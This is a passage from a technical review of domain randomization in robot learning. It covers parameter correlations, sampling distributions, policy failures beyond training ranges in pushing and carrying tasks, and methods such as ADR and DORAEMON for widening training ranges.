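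Dependence between parameters can change the success rate even when each parameter keeps the same range and distribution, so a list of uniform ranges does not fully specify a test. Suppose that mass and friction in the gripper test are still uniform over their old ranges but rise together, so the lightest object is the most slippery and the heaviest is the least. The 20 N policy then succeeds every time. It succeeds 85% of the time if mass and friction are drawn independently, and 75% if the relationship is reversed, so that the heaviest object is the most slippery.

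Separate draws can also produce combinations of properties that real objects don't have. *SimVLA* (2026), a project that trains mobile robots in simulated kitchens, lists uniform ranges of 0.2 to 0.6 for an object's static friction, which resists the start of sliding, and 0.1 to 0.5 for its dynamic friction, which resists continued sliding. For ordinary dry materials, the dynamic coefficient is no higher than the static one. If the program draws the two separately and doesn't correct the result, dynamic friction is higher in 28% of worlds.

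In *RoboTwin-Phys*, mass and size vary independently, mass from 0.125 to 4 times nominal and size from 0.85 to 1.05 times. Density is proportional to mass divided by size cubed, so it ranges from 0.11 to 6.5 times nominal. This range is reasonable for a carton, which may be empty or full, but a solid wooden block at 6.5 times its normal density would be heavier than an aluminium block of the same size.

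Zhang and colleagues noticed a related problem with the centre of mass, which they normally shift by up to 1.5 cm along each axis. Their hammer is so slender that this shift could put its centre of mass outside the hammer, so they reduced the limit to 2 mm for that task and set special ranges for eight others. Narrower limits remove impossible objects, but they also remove some possible ones, and the values are still drawn independently.

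Tying parameters together is more precise. Liu and colleagues calculate each object's baseline mass from its density and resized volume, then apply the random mass multiplier, so a larger copy of an object is heavier unless the multiplier offsets the difference. *Whole-Body Dexterity* (2026) gives every object a mass between 0.4 and 1.2 kg regardless of its size, but scales its rotational inertia with the mass. Without that scaling, a heavier object would be harder to lift but no harder to spin.

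*Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) has a more general method for the parts of walking robots. Ten numbers describe how a rigid body's mass is distributed: the mass, the three coordinates of its centre and six inertia values. They can be arranged in a four-by-four matrix that is positive definite (the matrix counterpart of a positive number) whenever the body is physically possible. The method perturbs a kind of square root of this matrix, so every draw gives a possible body.

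Independent draws can also affect what a policy learns. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), implausible or inconsistent combinations of parameters can teach the wrong invariances, which are the differences a policy learns to ignore. If size and mass vary separately, a policy can't learn to expect larger objects to be heavier. That hurts performance on solid objects, where size is a useful clue to mass, but it may help with closed boxes, which look the same full or empty. Independent sampling can therefore be sensible for parameters that do vary separately, or that the robot can't judge by looking.

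### When uniform sampling is defensible

Uniform sampling is a good way to search a range when nobody knows which parts matter. It covers the chosen coordinate evenly, whereas sampling friction log-uniformly from 0.1 to 1.2 puts only 7% of the simulated worlds above 1. Another group needs only the minimum and maximum of each parameter to repeat the test.

Uniform sampling also provides a common measure for comparing methods. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* compares policies trained on differently shaped distributions by their coverage, the share of 4,096 uniformly drawn worlds in which a policy's reward passes a threshold. About 41 of those worlds would fall in a corner that makes up 1% of the parameter box. Coverage is a share of that box in the chosen coordinates, and it doesn't measure how often a real robot would succeed.

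The uniform distribution is harder to defend as a description of the world. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object in *PIN-WM* that unconstrained uniform sampling generates a space far larger than the real one. They instead estimate an object's mass, friction and bounciness from a few real pushes and perturb those estimates. A Gaussian distribution similarly puts most draws near a best guess. It has no limits, however, so a program must discard or clip impossible values such as a negative mass.

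A Gaussian can also represent dependence, through a covariance matrix that records which parameters vary together. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies a method that fits both the mean and the covariance to recorded motions of the real system. Many researchers leave these correlations out. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) uses a Gaussian that treats every parameter as independent "for simplicity" and leaves correlations to future research. RoboVerse's tutorial leaves them as an extension for the user.

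Some training methods use Beta distributions, which stay between two limits but can concentrate draws anywhere between them. Others learn the distribution while the policy trains. In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) found that uniform sampling could produce inconsistent policies, so their method learns to sample the most informative worlds more often. The flow-based method uses a neural network that can reproduce dependencies between parameters, including several separate clusters of solvable worlds. Independent Beta distributions can't represent such clusters without also sampling the combinations between them.

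## What happens to a policy at the edges of its training range?

The physics doesn't change at the limit of a training range, so for a policy trained on objects of up to 8 kg, an 8.1 kg object is hardly more difficult than a 7.9 kg one. Beyond the limit, the policy may keep working, get gradually worse, or go from working to failing over a narrow band of values. It can also fail well inside the range. Researchers test how a trained policy behaves beyond the limit by running it on values outside the range, and they learn most if they change one parameter at a time and record how the policy fails as well as how often.

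### Pushing objects heavier than any in training

*A Reach-to-Push Curriculum for Learning Non-Prehensile Loco-Manipulation Across Object Families* (Temesgen, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studies this question with a simulated four-legged robot that pushes boxes and cylinders across a floor with its arm. One neural network sends commands to the arm and to a second, already trained network that moves the legs. The object starts 1.5 to 2.5 m from the goal, and an episode lasts 30 seconds. Under the stricter of two success criteria, the object must end the episode upright, within 10 cm of the goal and within 10° of the goal's orientation. Orientation doesn't count for cylinders.

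The policy receives the object's position and orientation from the simulator, but not its mass or friction. A module is meant to infer such properties from recent motion, but its output settled at a nearly constant value, so Temesgen and colleagues treat the policy as reacting only to what it currently observes. They trained the policy on 50 boxes and 50 cylinders, then moved one property at a time outside its training range.

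| Property | Training range | Out-of-range test |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 2–8 kg | 8–18 kg |
| Static friction | 0.6–1.2 | 0.1–0.6 |
| Centre-of-mass offset | none | up to 10 cm along each horizontal axis |
| Width and length | 0.25–0.75 m | 0.25–1.25 m |
| Height | 0.4–1.0 m | 0.4–1.8 m |

In the geometry test, every object had at least one dimension outside the training range. Another test combined the higher masses, the lower friction and the shifted centre of mass. Each test used 500 new objects of each shape, so the success rates are accurate to about four percentage points.

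| Test | Boxes | Cylinders |
|---|---|---|
| In range | 77.0% | 90.2% |
| Centre of mass | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Friction | 69.0% | 88.6% |
| Geometry | 57.2% | 77.4% |
| Mass | 36.4% | 41.4% |
| Mass, friction and centre of mass | 69.2% | 87.0% |

Extra mass alone cuts the success rate by more than half. The combined test uses the same range of masses, yet the policy does about as well as it does with low friction alone. In these tests, putting more parameters outside their training ranges did not make the task harder.

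### The force needed to slide an object

As with the carton in *SIMPACT*, sliding an object across a level floor takes a force of $\mu m g$, which depends on mass and friction only through their product. An 18 kg object with a friction coefficient of 0.3 takes 53 N to move, the same as a 5.4 kg object with a coefficient of 1. The largest force in training is 1.2 × 8 × 9.81 = 94 N, at the corner of the range where the heaviest object has the highest friction.

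| Test | Mass (kg) | Friction | Force to slide the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| In range | 2–8 | 0.6–1.2 | 12–94 N |
| Friction | 2–8 | 0.1–0.6 | 2–47 N |
| Mass | 8–18 | 0.6–1.2 | 47–212 N |
| Mass, friction and centre of mass | 8–18 | 0.1–0.6 | 8–106 N |

Temesgen and colleagues counted an object as "not moved" if it never came within 50 cm of the goal. Across all 6,000 test episodes, the robot failed in this way with 0.5% of the objects that needed less than 90 N of force to move, and with 64% to 88% of those that needed more than 120 N. The change happens at about 94 N. Only the mass test goes far beyond this force, and 70% of its objects need more than 94 N. In the combined test only 2% do, because low friction offsets the extra weight.

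An object can therefore fall outside a training range without being harder to push. An 18 kg object, more than twice as heavy as the heaviest training object, takes less than 94 N to push if its friction coefficient is below 0.53.

Most failures with heavy objects are not near misses. Relaxing the success criterion to 15 cm and 15° raised the success rate for boxes only from 36.4% to 39.6% in the mass test. In the friction test, the rate rose from 69.0% to 78.6%, which means that many slippery boxes ended up close to the goal.

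### Toppling and overshooting

Geometry causes a different failure, tipping. Like the carton, an object with a base of width $w$ tips if the robot pushes it higher than $w/(2\mu)$. With a friction coefficient of 1.2 and a base of 25 cm, that height is 10 cm above the floor. Mass cancels out, so a heavier object tips at the same height.

Tall objects topple more easily because they leave more room to push too high and because they tip over at a smaller angle. A uniform box as tall as it is wide tips over at 45°, and one four times as tall as it is wide tips over at 14°. In the tests, 0.2% of objects no taller than their width toppled, compared with 82% of those more than four times as tall as they were wide. The largest height-to-width ratio in training was four, from an object 1 m tall and 25 cm wide.

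As with mass and friction, the separate limits on height and width are a poor guide to difficulty. A box 1.8 m tall and 1.25 m wide is outside both ranges, but its height-to-width ratio of 1.4 is common in training. Toppling explains only part of the performance loss in the geometry test, where 17% of the boxes and 14% of the cylinders fell over, about two fifths of the failures with boxes and three fifths of those with cylinders. Wide boxes are also harder to turn, and the policy has to push them in different places to reach the goal orientation.

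An object's toppling limit can depend on where the robot pushes it. In *Dynamic object goal pushing with mobile manipulators through model-free constrained reinforcement learning* (2025), a policy that observed only the object's pose learned to push thinner objects lower, which kept them stable.

The centre of mass interacts with friction in a similar way. If it lies a distance $d$ closer to the edge over which the object tips, the greatest safe pushing height drops to $(w/2-d)/\mu$, and lower friction raises that height again. This may be why cylinders lost 16 points when only the centre of mass moved, but 3 points in the combined test, where friction was also lower. It can't be the whole explanation, since boxes lost only 5 points from the same shift.

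Low friction also lets an object slide farther after release. An object released at speed $v$ slides a distance of $v^2/(2\mu_d g)$, where $\mu_d$ is the dynamic friction coefficient, which was 0.8 times the static one in these simulations. At 0.5 m/s, an object with static friction of 0.6 stops within 3 cm, and one with static friction of 0.1 slides 16 cm, which is more than the 10 cm tolerance. Temesgen and colleagues had added a final training stage that rewarded the policy for leaving the object at rest, but 18% of the objects with friction below 0.2 still left the goal area after reaching it, compared with 3.1% of those in the training range.

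Overshooting can also happen inside a training range. *HeLoM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a six-legged robot to push objects of 5 to 15 kg with friction from 0.3 to 0.8. The robot succeeded in 95.6% of 1,000 simulated episodes drawn from those ranges, and the failures mainly involved light, slippery objects that slid too far. The same push accelerates a light object more, so it is moving faster when the robot lets go. Pushing is therefore difficult at both the low and high ends of the sliding-force range.

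Stopping short is the only failure in the four-legged robot's tests that has little to do with the training range. The rate rises from 7% when the object has to turn by less than 30° to 16% for turns of 90° to 150°, even though training included random goal orientations. The robot has to correct position and orientation with the same pushes, and correcting one can undo the correction to the other.

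### Limits of the policy and limits of the robot

The boundary near 94 N may exist because the policy never learned to push harder than training required, or because the robot's motors and the grip of its feet limit the force. Temesgen and colleagues write that the limit of the forces seen in training becomes "a boundary of capability". They trained no policy on heavier objects, however, so their experiment can't show whether the limit is learned or physical.

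Their results suggest that the robot can sometimes exceed 94 N. Only 30% of the objects in the mass test need less force than that, but the policy succeeded with 36.4% of the boxes and 41.4% of the cylinders. It must therefore have succeeded with some objects that needed more force than any training object, amounting to at least 6% of the boxes and 11% of the cylinders. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed motor limit of 94 N, though the robot may not be able to exceed that force reliably.

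Other studies provide clearer evidence by comparing several policies on the same robot. *VOFA* (Hu, Xu et al., 2026) trained a humanoid robot to push boxes of 1 to 8 kg with friction from 0.1 to 1.0, and tested it in simulation on boxes of up to 12 kg. One network chose the movements and another controlled the body. The body controller was trained both with and without random forces on the robot's hands. The study also compared a policy that used a depth camera with one that received the box's exact relative position and orientation. Neither received the box's mass.

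| Input and body controller | 1–3 kg | 3–5 kg | 5–8 kg | 8–12 kg (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position, trained with forces | 97.4% | 98.2% | 97.5% | 87.9% |
| Camera, trained with forces | 93.5% | 93.3% | 89.2% | 69.0% |
| Camera, trained without forces | 71.0% | 62.7% | 48.7% | 32.0% |

The robot and the boxes are the same in every row, so the motors can't explain the differences between rows. The policy given exact positions got 87.9% on unseen masses, so the camera policy's drop to 69.0% must also be partly due to what it learned or observed.

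The largest sliding force in this robot's training was 78 N. If friction in the test was uniform over the training range, about 21% of the 8–12 kg boxes needed more than that. The policy with exact positions succeeded with 87.9% of the boxes, so even if all its failures were among that 21%, it must have succeeded with at least two fifths of the boxes that needed more force than any in training.

On the real robot, Hu and colleagues also pushed a 17 kg box, about twice the heaviest in training. Pushing it takes less than 78 N if its friction coefficient with the floor is below 0.47. They don't report the floor's friction, so the force needed may have been well inside the training range even though the mass was outside it.

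All training objects had the same density, so heavier objects were always larger. At four times the normal mass, *PiHand* still succeeded in 64% of trials, so the simulated hands could move most of these objects. The success rates of its two baselines fell much further because of what their policies had learned.

At the edge of its training range, a policy can reach the limits of the robot's motors, which training cannot raise. Sleiman, Hammoud and colleagues (2026), in *HLO-AMP*, trained a humanoid to pick up a box with both arms, carry it and put it down, using masses from 0.5 to 8 kg. While the real robot handled a 7 kg box, torque reached 116% of the rated limit at its waist, 114% at one ankle and 107% at one elbow. The robot completed two of three attempts with 7 kg and none of three with 8 kg, and some of the 8 kg runs ended when it overheated and shut down. The training range therefore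 ends at about the limit of this robot's strength.

Training still matters below that limit. In simulation, the same humanoid succeeded with 70.5% of boxes weighing 4 kg or more, but with 19.7% when it used a body controller trained without a box.

### Changing size, mass and disturbances on one robot

In simulation, Sleiman and colleagues also scaled three conditions beyond their training ranges. The table shows success relative to the normal rate of 80.7%.

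| Change | Relative success |
|---|---|
| Pushes on the box three times as strong | 0.98 |
| Box dimensions changed by 15% | 0.87–0.99 |
| Box dimensions changed by 30% | 0.65–0.75 |
| Mass range tripled (average 10.3 kg) | 0.50 |

Stronger pushes hardly matter because the robot can pick up a box again after dropping it. The share of episodes with a dropped box rose only from 26.8% to 29.1%. Sleiman and colleagues conclude that the policy is most sensitive to dimensions, then to mass, although tripling the mass causes the largest loss in the table. Their ranking makes sense relative to how much each parameter changes, since a 30% change in dimensions lowers the success rate by a quarter to a third, whereas mass has to triple to halve it. Which parameter matters more in practice also depends on how much boxes vary, and a carton's mass can easily triple when someone fills it.

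The training range for size consists of three boxes. The smallest is a cube with 32 cm edges, and the largest measures 54 by 39 by 42 cm. Enlarging the small cube by 15% gives a 37 cm cube, which lies between the smallest and largest training boxes but matches none of the three. The policy therefore has to interpolate between three examples, which a table entry of "32 to 54 cm" would not show.

The new sizes also change where the arms grasp the box. The policy still works despite some of these changes. The real robot moved a light cube with 60 cm edges, larger than any training box along every axis, in all three attempts. These trials didn't test a box that was both large and heavy.

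The 20-second limit in the stress tests makes the effect of mass look larger. With normal masses, extending the limit to 40 seconds raised success on boxes of 4 kg or more from 70.5% to 80.2%, because the robot had more time to recover from drops. Some of the attempts that failed with tripled masses might therefore have succeeded with more time.

### A range with no visible edge

Sometimes tests show no decline in success at the edges of the training range. In *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso*, Johnson, Alessi and colleagues (2025) trained a robot with two inflatable arms to hug large boxes and lift them. The boxes weighed 0.5 to 10 kg and measured 20 to 60 cm in width and depth and 50 to 125 cm in height. On 1,000 new boxes from the same ranges, the policy succeeded 94.1% of the time. Success had a rank correlation of −0.08 with mass and 0.14 with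 height. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the policy generalized well over these ranges.

The low correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because a rank correlation cannot reach −1 with only 59 failures in 1,000. If the 59 heaviest boxes had been the ones that failed, the correlation would have been about −0.41. If the masses were uniformly distributed, a value of −0.08 means that the failed boxes averaged about 6.1 kg and the others about 5.2 kg.

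The pattern is slightly stronger for height. By the same calculation, failed boxes averaged about 75 cm tall and the others 88 cm. The team suggests that the robot may not grasp short boxes as well because a safety limit keeps its torso from crushing its arms against the floor.

The task was also easy for the robot within these ranges. The team guided training with a fixed sequence of movements that does not depend on the box, and that sequence alone lifted 93.1% of the boxes. They chose the ranges so that the boxes fit the robot's workspace but were too large for an ordinary grasp, and they drew the test boxes from the same ranges. The test therefore measured how the policy behaves inside the ranges, but not where it would begin to fail.

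In a second test, the simulator pulled each box down with 100 N, the weight of about 10 kg, for one second in every two. The learned policy's success rate fell to 85.0%, and the share of boxes that tipped over rose from 2.5% to 10.0%. The fixed sequence's success rate fell to 82.2%. The learned policy corrected its grip and lost fewer boxes to slipping, but some of its corrections tipped the box over.

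### Sharp boundaries that look gradual

Whether a policy fails suddenly or gradually depends partly on which quantity the researcher plots. Suppose the four-legged robot could push any object that needs up to 94 N and none that needs more. If friction were uniformly distributed between 0.6 and 1.2, the share of objects it could move would depend on mass as follows.

| Mass | 8 kg | 10 kg | 12 kg | 14 kg | 16 kg |
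|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects that need 94 N or less | 100% | 60% | 33% | 14% | 0% |

A perfectly sharp boundary in force looks like a gradual decline over 8 kg when plotted against mass. The policy's actual boundary is less sharp. A strict cut-off at 94 N, combined with the policy's normal success rate of 77.0% on boxes, would give 24% success in the mass test, but the policy achieved 36.4%. The failure rate still climbs steeply relative to the spread of forces in the test, from under 1% to more than 64% between 90 and 120 N.

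The smooth decline with mass in *HLO-AMP* is therefore not evidence of a gradual limit. Each point on the curve averages over a distribution of masses, and widening the distribution adds heavy boxes while keeping light ones, so the curve would be smooth even if the robot could lift every box up to some weight and none above it.

Finding the right predictor takes knowledge of the task. For pushing, the sliding force predicts whether the object moves, the height-to-base ratio predicts toppling, and friction alone predicts overshooting. For a two-finger pinch, doubling the mass should be as hard as halving the friction. *PiHand* tests both changes, and its results don't match that prediction.

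| Method | Loss with friction halved | Loss with mass doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Direct exploration | 8.0% | 17.6% |
| Hand-motion baseline | 6.8% | 35.8% |
| *PiHand* | 5.4% | 1.4% |

The losses are relative to each method's normal success rate. Extra mass hurts the two baselines much more than lower friction does, but it hurts *PiHand* slightly less. A formula for a static pinch doesn't account for the fact that a hand can carry an object on its fingers, where friction matters less than in a pinch. It also leaves out two effects of extra mass, which makes an object harder to accelerate along its path and pulls the fingers and wrist away from the angles the policy commands.

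A humanoid's ability to carry a box may depend mainly on the torque at its waist. A box of mass $m$ whose centre is a horizontal distance $d$ in front of the waist adds a torque of $mgd$, so a deeper box loads the waist more at the same mass. Sleiman and colleagues scaled mass and dimensions separately, so their results don't show whether the humanoid's failures depend on $mgd$.

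## Does training on wider ranges help?

Widening the training range helps a policy that fails on objects heavier or more slippery than those it trained on, but only up to a point. If the range is too wide, the policy may become cautious and do worse on ordinary objects in order to handle unusual ones, or it may not learn the task at all. How wide the range can be depends on whether the policy can infer physical conditions such as mass and friction, and on whether the range is wide from the start or grows during training.

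### Why wide ranges make policies cautious

A policy usually doesn't receive the object's mass or friction, so it has to act the same way in two worlds that give it the same observations.

Suppose a gripper lifts fragile objects, and each object breaks under more than three times the force needed to hold it. The force needed is $mg/2\mu$ per finger. If masses range from 1 to 1.5 kg and friction coefficients from 0.6 to 1.2, this force ranges from 4.1 to 12.3 N. A constant squeeze of 12.3 N per finger then holds every object and breaks none, because even the object that needs the least force survives up to 12.3 N.

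If the lower friction limit drops to 0.3, the hardest object to grip needs 24.5 N, which would break many of the others, so no single grip force works for every object. Because training maximizes average success, a policy that can only choose one force should settle on about 14.6 N.

| Constant squeeze | Success, friction 0.6–1.2 | Success, friction 0.3–1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3 N | 100% | 78% |
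| 14.6 N | 94% | 83% |

The stronger squeeze gains 5 points on the wider range but loses 6 on the original objects. The lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* describe the same effect in robots, where a policy trained on very different dynamics may behave conservatively even on the nominal robot. For precise tasks, they recommend measuring the important dynamics first and randomizing only around the remaining uncertainty.

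In *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) present DORAEMON, a training method designed to trade performance for a wider training range. It widens the range as long as the robot reaches the minimum score for success in at least half of the episodes. The researchers trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop, using minimum scores of 1,400, 1,600 and 1,800. Each time, the robot's median score fell to about the minimum as the range widened.

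### Working out the physics from the first contacts

A gripper that can adjust its squeeze avoids this trade-off. It can start at 4.1 N and squeeze harder until the object stops slipping, without breaking any object. The force at which slipping stops gives the ratio of mass to friction. This method requires information from earlier moments, which is why memory helped so much in the puck experiment by Peng and colleagues.

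The most detailed study of what such a memory contains is OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained one policy to turn a block to requested orientations and another to solve a Rubik's cube. Both policies were recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, and neither received the object's size or mass as input.

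The team trained a small separate network to predict, from the policy's internal state, whether the object's size and mass were above or below average. At the start of an episode, the predictions were close to chance, which is 50%. They soon became more than 80% accurate for size, but only 50–60% accurate for mass. The team suggests that size matters more for turning the faces of a cube. With eight size categories, the uncertainty about size fell from 3 bits to about 2 within five seconds and then stopped falling, which is like narrowing eight equally likely sizes to four. The policy seems to have kept only as much information as the task required.

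The policy's behaviour also changed. Over 10,000 simulated trials, the first turn of the whole cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later turns, which took about 4 seconds. When the team erased the policy's memory partway through a trial, the next turn was slow again. When they kept the memory but changed the physics, the policy also failed more often, presumably because it was still acting on what it had learned about the old physics.

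Memory doesn't guarantee this kind of adaptation. The pushing robot of Temesgen and colleagues had memory but never learned to infer object properties. Tiboni and colleagues found that adding a history of past observations sometimes made training worse. It helped reliably only when the critic, a second network that predicts future reward during training, received the true physical parameters. The robot doesn't need the critic after training, so this method doesn't require knowing the parameters of real objects.

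Inferring physics by touch also requires that the first contact do no lasting harm. A policy can learn from a cube that turns too slowly, but if a glass slips out of the fingers, the episode ends.

### Four widths on control benchmarks

Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested how wide a training range should be in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*. They trained policies on 18 standard control benchmarks, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated figure walk. These are not robot manipulation tasks, and the study did not use a real robot. They compared three learning algorithms: PPO, which learns only from fresh experience; SAC, which also reuses stored experience; and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the world and plans with it.

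The team trained each algorithm with no randomization and with four widths of randomization. They drew multipliers for mass, damping, motor strength, friction and link length uniformly. They then tested the policies on 15 worlds close to nominal and 15 "shifted" worlds, where every multiplier was some distance from 1. Shifted mass multipliers, for example, were 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30.

| Training range | Mass | Friction | Length | Training worlds within the shifted test ranges |
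|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.7–1.3 | 0.95–1.05 | 0% |
| Moderate | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.9–1.1 | 0.2% |
| Broad | 0.7–1.3 | 0.5–1.5 | 0.85–1.15 | 3.1% |
| Extensive | 0.5–1.8 | 0.3–2.0 | 0.8–1.2 | 0.2% |

Near nominal conditions, training with narrow randomization often beat training with none, but widening the range further could reduce the gain. On the shifted worlds, the broad and extensive ranges did not consistently beat the narrower ones, even though they were the only ranges that fully covered the test conditions. In one task, spinning an object with a finger, policies trained on a narrow range did well on shifted worlds entirely outside that range. No algorithm benefited from randomization more consistently than the others.

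One possible reason is that the policy rarely trains under the test conditions. The extensive range contains every shifted world, but only about one training episode in 500 shifts all five multipliers as the test requires (last column of the table, calculated from the published ranges).

Hamed and colleagues tested only the best of the training runs in each setting, so their results don't show how often wide ranges made training fail. They also used the standard forms of the algorithms, which have no memory of earlier steps, so a policy with memory might gain more from training on a wide range.

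### A range too wide to learn from

Box-pushing results from Tiboni and colleagues show that training on a fixed wide range can work badly. A seven-joint Franka arm had to push a 10 cm box to within 3 cm of a target. The box's centre of mass was off to one side by an unknown amount, so a push through the middle would turn the box. The simulation randomized the box's mass, friction and centre of mass, and the friction and damping of each joint, for a total of 17 parameters. Box mass ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 kg, surface friction from 0.03 to 0.5 and joint friction from 0.03 to 3.

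The team trained ten policies with each of five methods. One method used a single fixed world, and another sampled uniformly from the full ranges throughout training. The other three adjusted the distribution during training. LSDR fits a bell-shaped distribution to a target range, automatic domain randomization (ADR) moves one limit at a time, and DORAEMON reshapes the distributions of all parameters together. In simulation, the team tested on 10,000 worlds drawn uniformly from the full ranges. In the real world, they ran 30 trials per method, with three combinations of table surface and centre of mass.

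| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15% | 13% |
| Fixed wide range | 0.02% | 0% |
| LSDR | 38% | 47% |
| ADR | 30% | 27% |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% |

The policies with the fixed wide range trained on exactly the distribution used in the simulated test, yet they did far worse than policies trained in a single world. None of the ten policies learned anything useful, so the poor results came from a failure to learn rather than from caution. High joint friction makes it hard for an untrained arm to move the box at all, and an arm that never moves the box gets little reward to learn from. Under uniform sampling, all seven joint frictions fall in the lowest third of their range in only one world out of 2,187, so easy arms were rare. For this reason, the team started the other three methods at low joint friction.

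In 30 real trials per method, DORAEMON succeeded 18 times, LSDR 14 times, and the policy trained without randomization 4 times. DORAEMON's lead over LSDR could easily be chance, but its lead over training without randomization is unlikely to be.

Even DORAEMON produced its best policies at an intermediate stage of training, and success fell as the training distribution approached uniform sampling over the full ranges. The reported figures are for the saved policy from each run that had the highest success over the full ranges.

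Akkaya and colleagues also found that wide ranges are harder to learn from scratch. They trained new policies on each of four fixed ranges of increasing width, taken from one of their block-turning runs. Training took longer on wider ranges, and the policies trained on fixed ranges all learned more slowly than one whose range had grown gradually.

### Moving one limit at a time

Automatic domain randomization, the method Akkaya and colleagues developed, starts with one simulated world based on measurements of the real robot. Each parameter $\lambda_i$ has a lower limit $\phi_i^L$ and an upper limit $\phi_i^H$, which are equal at first. The program draws each parameter uniformly and independently between its limits:

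$$P_\phi(\lambda)=\prod_{i=1}^{d}U(\phi_i^L,\phi_i^H).$$

In half of the episodes, the program tests a limit.

1. It picks one parameter at random and fixes it at its lower or upper limit.
2. It draws all the other parameters from their current ranges and runs the policy.
3. After 240 such episodes at the same limit, it averages the results.
4. If the average is high enough, it moves the limit outward by a small step. If the average is too low, it moves the limit inward.

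For an upper limit, the quantity that the program compares with its thresholds is

$$\bar p_i^{H}=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\text{performance}(\lambda)\;\middle|\;\lambda_i=\phi_i^H\,\right].$$

Performance was the number of goals the hand reached in a row, up to 50. The range widened when the average was 20 or more and narrowed when it was 10 or less. The range could therefore widen even if the hand reached all 50 goals in 40% of the worlds and dropped the object immediately in the rest.

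The team measured how wide the ranges had become by their entropy per parameter,

$$\mathcal{H}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L),$$

and tested block-turning policies saved at different widths. The simulated score is an average over 500 trials on a separate, hand-chosen range, and the real score is an average over 10 trials.

| Training | Entropy per parameter | Training time | Goals in a row, simulation | Goals in a row, real hand |
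|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges | at most −0.35 | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, small | −0.88 | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| ADR, medium | −0.14 | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR, large | 0.13 | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, XL | 0.31 | longer | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| ADR, XXL | 0.39 | longer | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Policies trained on wider ranges did better on the real hand, but they had also trained for longer, and the last two used more computing power. The cleanest comparison is between the hand-chosen ranges and the large ADR range, because both policies trained for the same time with the same settings. They performed about equally in simulation, but the one with the wider range reached five times as many goals on the real hand.

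Wider training also left more information in the policy's memory. After 4.8 seconds, the separate network predicted whether the block was larger than average with 68% accuracy for the small training range and 83% for XL.

### Edges that pass and a corner that fails

The range that such a method reaches can include conditions in which the policy fails. For example, suppose the gripper that squeezes with 20 N and holds up to $4.08\mu$ kilograms is currently trained on friction from 0.3 to 1.2 and mass from 0.1 to 2 kg. Suppose also that the program widens a limit when at least 50% of the grasps at that limit succeed.

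With friction fixed at 0.3, the gripper holds up to 1.22 kg. The share of masses it can hold is

$$\frac{1.22-0.1}{2-0.1}=59\%.$$

With the mass fixed at 2 kg, the gripper needs a friction of at least 0.49. The share of friction values that meet this is

$$\frac{1.2-0.49}{1.2-0.3}=79\%.$$

The gripper passes the test at each limit, so the program widens the range in both directions. But where the two limits meet, the gripper has to hold 2 kg and can hold only 1.22 kg, so it fails every time.

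The failing corner remains even if the process continues. As the range extends to heavier objects, success at the low-friction limit falls, and the program has to raise that limit again. With the policy, the upper friction limit and the lower mass limit fixed, the process settles at a minimum friction of 0.42 and a maximum mass of 3.3 kg. The success rate is then exactly 50% along both edges, and at the corner the gripper can hold about half the object's weight.

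Adding easy simulated environments to the range also helps a limit pass. Raising the upper friction limit to 2 increases the success rate at the 2 kg mass limit from 79% to 89%.

As parameters are added, the number of corners grows much faster than the number of limits the program has to test. A range with 17 parameters has 34 limits and 131,072 corners. This is not a fault in ADR as a way of generating training data, because the failing corner appears in training, where a policy that can change its squeeze may learn to handle it. But the final limits mean only that the average result along each edge was good enough.

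### Widening as far as a success rate allows

DORAEMON replaces the separate tests with a single condition. Tiboni and colleagues look for the policy $\theta$ and sampling distribution $\nu_\phi$ that solve

$$\max_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathcal{H}(\nu_\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}(\text{success}\mid\theta,\phi)\ge\alpha,$$

where $\mathcal{H}(\nu_\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu_\phi}[\log\nu_\phi(\xi)]$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the sampled worlds are. The required success rate $\alpha$ is an average over all the worlds the distribution produces.

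The program alternates between training the policy on a batch of worlds and looking for a more spread-out distribution close to the current one. It predicts the success rate under a candidate distribution by reweighting the results it already has, so it doesn't need extra test episodes, whereas ADR runs half of its episodes at the limits. If the success rate has fallen below $\alpha$, the program moves to the nearby distribution with the highest predicted success, which is usually narrower.

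Each parameter has its own Beta distribution, which starts as a sharp peak and can flatten until it is uniform between two limits that the researcher has to choose.

Tiboni and colleagues used $\alpha=0.5$, which lets a policy fail in half of its training worlds. Stricter values of 0.75 and 0.9 kept the ranges narrower, and policies trained at 0.9 generalized less well over the full range on the hopping, walking and running benchmarks. Allowing more failure during training can therefore make a policy more capable, but the final range may include many worlds where success is impossible.

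With friction still between 0.3 and 1.2, the gripper, limited to 20 N, succeeds in 50% of worlds when masses are drawn uniformly from 0.1 to 6 kg. This meets the condition, so DORAEMON could widen the mass range all the way to an outer limit of 6 kg, even though the gripper can't hold anything heavier than 4.9 kg at the highest friction. ADR would not accept this range, because every grasp at 6 kg would fail.

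### Entropy depends on how the parameters are written

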